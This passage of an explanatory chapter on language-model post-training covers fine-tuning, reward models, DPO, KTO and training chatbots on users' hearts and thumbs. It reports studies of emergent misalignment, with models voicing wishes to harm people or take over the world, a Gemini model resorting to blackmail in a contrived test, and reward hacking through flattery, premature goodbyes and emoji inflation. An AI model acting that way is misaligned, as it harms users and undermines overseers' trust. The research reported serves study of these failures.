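The likely reason is that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually express the same opinion and differ in length, tone or style. To check, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked all the answers on one side as preferred. When they preferred the supporting side, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When they preferred the opposing side, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly changed the model's opinion in either direction, probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to the fine-tuned version. A weaker penalty allowed more change. So comparisons can change a model's opinions if the answers differ in opinion and the training method allows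 the model to change.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports similar evidence from far larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products on tests of harmful requests, needless refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating at a coding task. The team did not expect this result and warns that it may not hold for other model families.

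### Narrow examples, broad misconduct

The hardest result to explain as a change of format came from Betley, Tan and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models to answer simple coding requests with code that had security holes. Besides writing bad code, the resulting models expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when asked unrelated questions. This *emergent misalignment* differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets past a model's refusals, because the model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

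*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies that replicated the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Researchers also produced it with the smallest kind of adapter, which multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a grid of weights. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, that means 10,000 new numbers instead of 25 million. A very small addition is therefore enough to make a model behave badly, as well as to make it good at mathematics.

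Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, argue that the model learns general misconduct because it is easier to learn than writing insecure code while behaving well otherwise. Researchers can train a model to misbehave in only one area, but they have had to add a KL-divergence penalty against changes elsewhere.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misconduct also varied widely from question to question. They could partly predict which questions would elicit it by using the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training, so the pattern depends on the original model as well as on the bad examples.

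Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to behave well, undid this with further fine-tuning, and then trained them on the good examples again. The models regained the good behavior faster than they had first learned it, including in experiments on emergent misalignment. Apparently the further fine-tuning had suppressed what they first learned without erasing it.

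### Choosing a character

An account from Anthropic researchers would explain both the small amount of information and the large effects. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training picks out one such character, the Assistant, and refines it, so that each example is evidence about who the Assistant is. They acknowledge that the idea is older than their essay.

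An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the model predicts text as if the Assistant has a 90% chance of being a careful programmer, a 9% chance of being a careless one and a 1% chance of being a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, these programmers insert a security hole without mentioning it 0.1%, 10% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one insecure example, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the three characters to 6%, 60% and 34%. After a second, the probability of the malicious programmer rises to 74%. A malicious programmer is also likely to say alarming things about world domination, so the training also changes answers to questions that have nothing to do with code.

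Unlike a plain theory of copying, the account predicts that the effect of training depends on what the user asked for. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, and the example would give no evidence of which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed the prompts to request the security holes, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*, and training on the same answers no longer made the model broadly misaligned. The fine-tuning loss normally counts only the answer, so the model was learning to produce the same tokens in both cases. In a similarly odd result, a model trained on old-fashioned names for birds went on to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

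Researchers have also found evidence inside the models. They can find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" by taking its average activity while it writes as an evil character and subtracting its average activity while it writes as a harmless one. Adding this *persona vector* back while the model answers other questions makes the answers more evil. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted such vectors from Olmo 3 7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these early vectors still worked on the finished assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, a feature in GPT-4o that largely controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

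This is good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but weaker evidence that post-training only chooses a character. A direction for "French" would presumably survive post-training too, and Marks and colleagues point out that methods that look for familiar concepts are bad at finding new ones. The stages of post-training also affect these traits differently. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning on examples weakened only the effect of the "impolite" vector, while the effects of the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened when DPO began. This is in tension with the Gemini result, though how easily a vector can push a model differs from how the model behaves unprompted.

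Other findings suggest that "choosing a character" is too simple a picture:

- In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind's team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on the same 10,000 prompts with answers from different models. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it often refused to believe that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. With the answers from Olmo 3's training set, it largely did neither. Expressions of distress, however, hardly depended on whose answers it trained on. The team concluded that there is probably no single "Gemini-ness" that a model either picks up or doesn't.
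- *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters. The assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled, though the stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant.
- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related view in which the assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, and may inherit values that nobody intended.

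The Gemini experiment also suggests that replacing bad examples works better than deleting them. Between 5% and 10% of the prompts led to answers mentioning dates. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the model's confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently the model could still learn the confusion from the remaining answers, either because they suggested the same character or because they contained milder forms of the habit.

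Some model behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. Models have written that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an author who doesn't know the facts. That may be right, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support for it and any other behaviour can be explained as a mistake in the portrayal.

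In a more telling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the *user's* message. The user was about to report a coin toss that would decide whether the Assistant got a pleasant mathematics problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model gave the result leading to the mathematics problem a probability of 88%, and the other 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model gave the two results nearly equal probabilities. If post-training had changed only the model's picture of the Assistant, there would be no obvious reason for the Assistant's preferences to affect the model's predictions about the user's coin toss.

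Marks and colleagues don't claim the account is complete. They cite work in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained a new ability. They also expect longer post-training to be more likely to produce things that no character from pretraining would explain. But they report that the account became no worse at predicting how assistants behave during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

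## Training on human ratings

Bhatia and colleagues' finding about opinions applies to anything else developers want to teach with ratings. The ratings have to track the quality developers want to teach, and training has to turn them into changes in the model's probabilities.

### What counts as human feedback

The phrase "human feedback" covers data that people produce for very different reasons.

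Developers pay raters to compare answers according to written guidelines, which define what "better" means, for instance that accuracy comes before charm. Paid raters also have time to look things up. But they don't need the answers themselves, so they won't find out whether, for example, instructions for boiling an egg worked.

A thumbs rating comes from the person who asked the question. That person may know something no contractor could, such as that the egg came out raw when they followed the answer, but nobody gave them guidelines. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, too long, or correct but unwelcome. The people who bother to click are probably not typical users. They also rate only one answer, so the rating doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

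Companies also infer approval from behaviour that users never intended as a rating. Someone who continues a chat may be enjoying it, or may be asking again because the first answer failed. An emoji reaction is more deliberate but gives only narrow information. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, and they warn that this model, used alone, would give too much weight to positive tone. A heart doesn't show that an answer is true, and because hearts are rare, the lack of one means very little.

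Some data, such as the votes on Chatbot Arena, doesn't fit any of these descriptions neatly. Visitors to this public website ask their own questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Their choices are comparisons, but they follow no guidelines and actually want the answers. The format of the data determines which training methods will work, but its value depends more on who provided it and why.

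### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model might write, including answers that nobody has rated. Developers therefore train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. They usually build it by taking a language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

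The *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice.

| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
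| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose answer A says to boil the egg for eight minutes, answer B says two, and the reward model scores A one point higher. If the rater chose A, the update raises A's score and lowers B's with a strength of 0.27, the probability the formula had given to B being chosen. If the rater chose B, the update raises B's score and lowers A's with a strength of 0.73. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model has learned which features chosen answers tend to have.

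The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and a high score does not necessarily mean an answer is good. Chang and colleagues used one reward model to score the answers in three public collections of comparisons. In one collection, the preferred answers averaged 17.06 and the others 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The developers caution against using these numbers to rank the collections.

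The formula also treats disagreement between raters as random. A predicted preference of 73% means that 27 raters in 100 would choose the other answer and two raters choosing independently would agree about 61% of the time.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

Next, developers train the policy to write answers that score well. They start from the fine-tuned model, keep a frozen copy of it as the reference, and look for the policy that maximises

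expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model splits its answers evenly between a cold-water and a boiling-water method, and the reward model scores the boiling-water method one point higher. With β at 10, the best policy gives the boiling-water method 52.5% of the time, so training has barely changed the answers. With β at 1 the figure is 73%, and with β at 0.1 it is more than 99.99%.

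A small β therefore reduces variety and amplifies the effect of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model would write a certain string of compliments once in a million answers, and the reward model wrongly scores it two points above everything else. With β at 1, the best policy writes it about seven times in a million. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes almost nothing else. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves the diversity of its answers.

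The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree. If 60% of them prefer one answer and 40% the other, the fitted scores differ by about 0.41. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. After training with β at 1, it reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. With β at 0.1, it gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time, even if nobody decided to overrule the minority.

Developers can't compute the best policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The classic way to approach it is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In each round of answering, scoring and updating, the software takes the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model, and subtracts β times the logarithm of that ratio from the score. It then compares the result with the score that another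 network, the value model, predicts from the text so far, rather than with an average over several attempts.

PPO also clips the updates. Once a token's probability has moved by, for example, 20% since the policy wrote the answer, the software stops rewarding further movement in that direction until the next round. This limits how much the policy changes in each round, in addition to the KL penalty's limit on its total distance from the starting point. PPO takes a lot of computation because it needs new answers throughout training and usually keeps four models running: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

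### Dropping the reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same goal without the sampling or the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and that reward can be read off its probabilities, except for the troublesome Z(x). But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy, the reference and the comparisons:

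loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

Here w is the answer the rater chose, l is the one they rejected, and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt.

At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long and β is 0.1. If training raises the probability of each token in the chosen answer by 5% and lowers that of each token in the rejected one by 5%, these small changes add up over the length of the answers, and the bracket comes to about 10. Multiplied by β, that is a score gap of 1, which gives a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31.

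The update is strongest for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate when they left out this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap, so it falls even if both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater has seen.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas PPO learns from scores on answers the policy writes during training. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO for this reason. Liu, Shi and Sun judge that an explicit reward model can be worth the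 extra work when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about raters are wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well.

### Learning from a single thumbs-down

Neither formula works for a thumbs rating, because there is no second answer whose score can be subtracted. The simplest solution is to train a reward model as a classifier that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up. If it predicts 0.8 and the user gives a thumbs-down, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the update lowers the score of that answer and others like it. Developers can then train the policy on these scores with PPO. The classifier's scores have a fixed meaning, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, but it also has to learn that some questions attract happier users than others.

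Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a way to train the policy on such ratings directly. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO uses a reference point in place of the missing answer. Let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, and let z₀ be the KL divergence, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. With the default settings, the loss is

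- 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for an answer with a thumbs-up
- 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an answer with a thumbs-down

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to "Boil the egg for two minutes", and β is 0.1. Before any training, r and z₀ are both 0, and the loss is 0.5. The gradient pushes the answer's log-probability down with a strength of 0.025. When the answer is ten times less likely than it was, r is −2.3 and the loss is 0.44. When it is 22,000 times less likely, r is −10 and the loss is 0.27. Beyond that the gradient weakens, falling to 0.0007 when r reaches −50.

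The push is just as weak at +50, where the policy has made the disliked answer vastly more likely despite the rating. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because a rating that conflicts so strongly with everything else the policy has learned may be a misclick. But the rating may also be correct, in which case the model badly needs to learn from it.

For approved answers, the reference point z₀ stops the policy from improving its score just by making every rated answer more likely, because z₀ would rise too. In practice, the software estimates z₀ with little computation by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

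The calculation doesn't include the answer "eight minutes". The probability taken from "two" goes to the other answers roughly in proportion to what they already had, so the model may well move to "three". A comparison with a good answer would have trained the model toward that answer.

Even so, KTO matched or beat DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues tested both on models of 1 to 30 billion weights. For KTO, they split up the comparisons and labelled every winner good and every loser bad, while DPO had the intact pairs. In one experiment, KTO solved 53.5% of school mathematics problems against DPO's 40.0%, though the two were within half a point on a broad knowledge test. When the researchers kept only one answer from each pair, KTO still solved 50.0% of the mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-weight Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good answers and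 counted the rest more heavily.

These labels were converted from comparisons, however. Raters had judged both answers to every prompt, whereas real thumbs ratings come only from users who decide to click, perhaps because they are annoyed. When both answers were bad, the conversion also wrongly labels the less bad one good. The experiments show that a policy can learn from unpaired labels, but not that real thumbs ratings are as good as paid comparisons.

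### How far raters agree

Agreement rates published since InstructGPT's 73% vary widely, mostly depending on how narrow the question is. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether an answer broke one stated rule, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of cases. In *TaP* (2025), annotators who could choose either answer or a tie agreed nearly 80% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive, and agreement was 56%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

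Some disagreement comes from carelessness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a widely used family of reward models, had people relabel a human-verified set of comparisons without AI tools. They reproduced the original labels 81% of the time in one group of tasks and 76% in another. Tone, expectations about how much an answer should contain, and individual taste also contributed to the disagreement.

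Statisticians can give each rater a reliability number that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores. With a gap of 1, a rater with reliability 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the same person may be reliable about one subject and unreliable about another. A reliability number also can't properly describe a rater who understands both answers perfectly but has different preferences from other raters. If half the raters like a brisk cookery answer and half like a chatty one, the reward model gives the two equal scores, though hardly any rater likes them equally. Developers could train separate reward models for different groups or individuals, but they would still have to choose whose preferences the assistant should follow, which more data can't settle.

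Public collections of comparisons have the same problems. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five that developers often use for DPO, using an independent reward model to score both answers in each pair. In four of the collections, the answer labelled as better got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The labels in the fifth, which contains only code, matched the scores more often, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a clumsy explanation.

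People disagree with one another so often that a reward model that predicted the typical rater perfectly would still contradict many individual labels, and real reward models also have faults. The 20–30% figure therefore doesn't show that this share of the labels is mistaken. In UltraFeedback, one of the audited collections, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller collection of 190,000 pairs, keeping mainly those with clear prompts and labels that matched the reward model's scores. Averaged over 14 tests, a Llama model trained on it scored 2.1 points higher than one trained on the best original collection, which was over 40% larger. A Qwen model gained 2.5 points in the same comparison. Filtering on those two criteria alone had helped less and made the Llama model worse at following instructions and writing code, so the researchers put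 back some pairs from underrepresented kinds of task. The tests mostly measure knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they show that the filtered data trains more capable models but give little evidence of whether it reflects people's preferences better.

### What reward models learn by accident

Liu, Shi and Sun give an example in which two models were asked about the president of South Africa. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which is up to date, longer, more cautious and more polite, but the label doesn't record which of these qualities mattered.

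The accidental features can add up over a whole dataset. In the three collections that Chang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were on average 8%, 18% and 69% longer than the rejected ones. Part of this difference reflects quality, because longer answers often contain more. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found the length bias in human preferences consistent but modest, and far too weak to predict a rater's choice by itself.

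A slight preference in the ratings can still become a strong one in the trained model, for the same reason that a 60–40 split can become 98–2. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight preference for length. Length is the best-known example, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists others that researchers have measured, including paragraph breaks, bold text and the exclamation mark in "Sure!".

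To separate these features from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to change one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the majority's choice conflicted with those of reward models and AI judges in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

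By contrast, people shared the reward models' preference for lists, and a strong preference in a reward model is an error only if people don't share it. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but conflicted with people's preferences only about 15% of the time.

The people whose ratings trained those reward models had milder versions of the same preferences. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or jargon-filled answer was marked as worse, which reduced the models' rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

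Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now overcorrect for it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. An older reward model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, scored it so low that the short wrong answer sometimes scored higher.

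All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Adding such a phrase to the correct answer cut the rate at which they picked it by 22.6% on average. Training against scores like these would discourage the admissions of ignorance that some developers try to teach with examples.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward model. For length, they averaged the model's internal activity on padded answers, subtracted its average activity on concise ones, and removed the resulting direction before the model computed its score. The method also worked for hedging and the order in which options appear. It did not work well for flattery or for a bias they found toward the writing style of particular language models, neither of which seems to lie along a single direction.

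Chang and colleagues addressed the length of Rufus-Air's answers during reinforcement learning. The answers had grown longer over earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful. In the final stage, the team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and ignored the human labels. Rufus-Air wrote new answers, and an open reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, scored them. The team used GRPO, a relative of PPO explained in a later section, as the optimiser. A linear penalty reduced the scores of overlong answers, but only if those scores were positive.

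That condition is odd, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. The original answers to these prompts had negative average scores, so the penalty would not have applied to a typical one, however long it was. The trained policy's answers may score higher.

After this stage, the model's win rate, as judged by another language model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on a set of difficult open-ended prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% in creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests the team monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. The team also tried prompts with complicated requirements, but the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met them.

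Corrections for length have drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews work in which two common corrections made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Suppressing one accidental feature can also lead training to reinforce another. For example, a model that can no longer score higher by writing more may start using more bold type.

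### When a model does the rating

By that stage, no person was rating Rufus-Air's answers, although human judgements had helped shape the reward model. Developers can go further and have a language model make the comparisons, guided by written principles. In such methods, according to Rafailov and colleagues, people supply only a text rubric.

The best-known version is *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. A model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers using a principle from a short list, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual.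 AI therefore replaced human raters only for harmlessness.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It mainly explains how Claude should behave and why, with firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, whereas the earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the document at several stages of training to write material explaining it, conversations in which it is relevant, and answers that fit it. They also use it to rank possible answers. Only the rankings are ratings; the written answers are example conversations of the kind used in supervised fine-tuning, so the same document can provide two different training signals.

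AI raters often match people about as well as people match each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, an AI judge deciding whether answers broke a given rule agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared replies in conversations about dementia care, and its AI judge matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge of persuasiveness matched the majority 72% of the time, although individual raters agreed on only 56% of pairs. A majority is easier to match than a single person because voting cancels some of the noise in individual ratings.

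Averages like these can hide shared mistakes. In *TaP*, different AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. A person who misunderstands the guidelines affects only their own ratings, but several models may misread a principle in the same way, and their agreement will then look like reliability.

People still choose the principles, decide which prompts to use and check samples of the results. Earlier human writing and ratings also shaped the model that applies the principles. But no person has read the particular answers being compared, so calling the result human feedback is misleading, and many researchers call it AI feedback instead. Its quality depends on how well the rating model interprets the text. A principle such as "Be helpful without being preachy" may be clear to its author but still leave most of the decision to the rating model.

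Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much an expert's written guidance can improve a weaker rater. They trained a small model to write short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores improved the small model most. Training on scores from a weak grader that had the expert's instructions produced 8% of that improvement. Giving the grader rubrics based on the expert's comments raised this to as much as 35%, with about a fiftieth as many expert judgements as direct training. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full written assessments raised it to around 80%, with up to twenty times fewer judgements than direct training. A grader fine-tuned on the scores without the reasons was much easier for the small model to exploit.

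## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions

Paid raters and AI judges stand in for the people who will use an assistant. Meta and OpenAI have also trained deployed chatbots on users' own reactions, and both have published accounts of what improved and what went wrong.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* uses hearts rather than thumbs partly because hearts best predicted which users would come back. When a new user's first-day heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day,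 but users who give more hearts that day may just be people who like chatbots.

The team's reward model is a classifier trained on a million messages to predict hearts. A tenth of the messages had hearts, far more than in real traffic. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the classifier scores the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also averaged its scores for ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested the models on them. But nobody had trained those ten models to earn hearts, and a predictor that works on ordinary answers can fail once a model is trained to raise its scores. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

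The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on paid annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

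| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Needless refusals | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 9.7% increase is 97, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person can give many hearts.

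The researchers describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed zero point. If the scores are on the formula's own scale, a gap of 0.25 means that the helpfulness model gives the baseline's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred, which is a real but modest loss. Safety became slightly worse in both versions, and tripling the weight on hearts did not worsen it further.

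The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. When one user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while the version with a weight of 0.1 ended by assuring them that tough times are temporary and offering a list of resources.

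Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many closing questions as the baseline. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A classifier trained on this data can't distinguish a goodbye that prompted the heart from one that just came when a contented person was about to leave. Training then made the model say goodbye before the user did. The most strongly trained version replied "Bye!" to several unclear messages in a row, and the researchers also report sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

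They found no visible reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) in the version with the lower weight. That seems generous, since that version's rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and in one of their examples it answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, but did not test this.

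### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Another Meta team made engagement its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 and deployed the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. For each new version, they collected recent conversations, asked annotators which of two answers was more engaging, and updated the reward models before training the chat model again. These paid comparisons provided the main reward, and users' reactions were secondary.

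The team tested each deployed version for seven days on randomly chosen users. They measured *breadth*, how regularly people engaged during the week, and *depth*, how much they engaged if they did so at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as letting users ask their characters for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9.

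The frequent updates mattered too. In one comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model on conversations with either the latest version or older versions. Training on the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

The models also became better at staying in character, and violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But they did worse at some other tasks. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. A week of engagement data also can't show whether the conversations were good for users.

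Version 12 was the exception. With real users, breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, compared with 50–65% for typical successful versions. Its win rate on conversations from internal testers had been only 43.7%, which was a warning, and its emoji use had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning sign, a rule based largely on this one failure.

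Correcting the reward model is not always enough to prevent such habits. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly raise an answer's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was apparently copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it was continuing.

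The team also trained models to predict five user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation agreed well with the annotators' preferences, but Nie and colleagues found four biases that made reactions unsuitable as a direct reward:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows. If someone asks how long to boil an egg and the model asks whether they like a soft yolk, the useful question earns nothing. The prediction model therefore favoured wordy answers over questions.
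- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the prediction model favoured flattery.
- The ratio of approval to disapproval differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict it by recognising the activity, without judging the answer at all.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

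The second bias is much the same as the one that produced the goodbyes on Meta AI. After these findings and the failure of version 12, the team decided not to use reactions as a direct reward. It uses the two better predictions only as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers will become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The biases are still in the data, but the model learns less of them this way, because picking the best of, say, eight answers makes any particular answer at most eight times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning can repeat that selection thousands of times.

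Version 12's failure is weaker evidence against training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than it may appear. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to a reward model, and most of the training data for their reward models came from paid annotators.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

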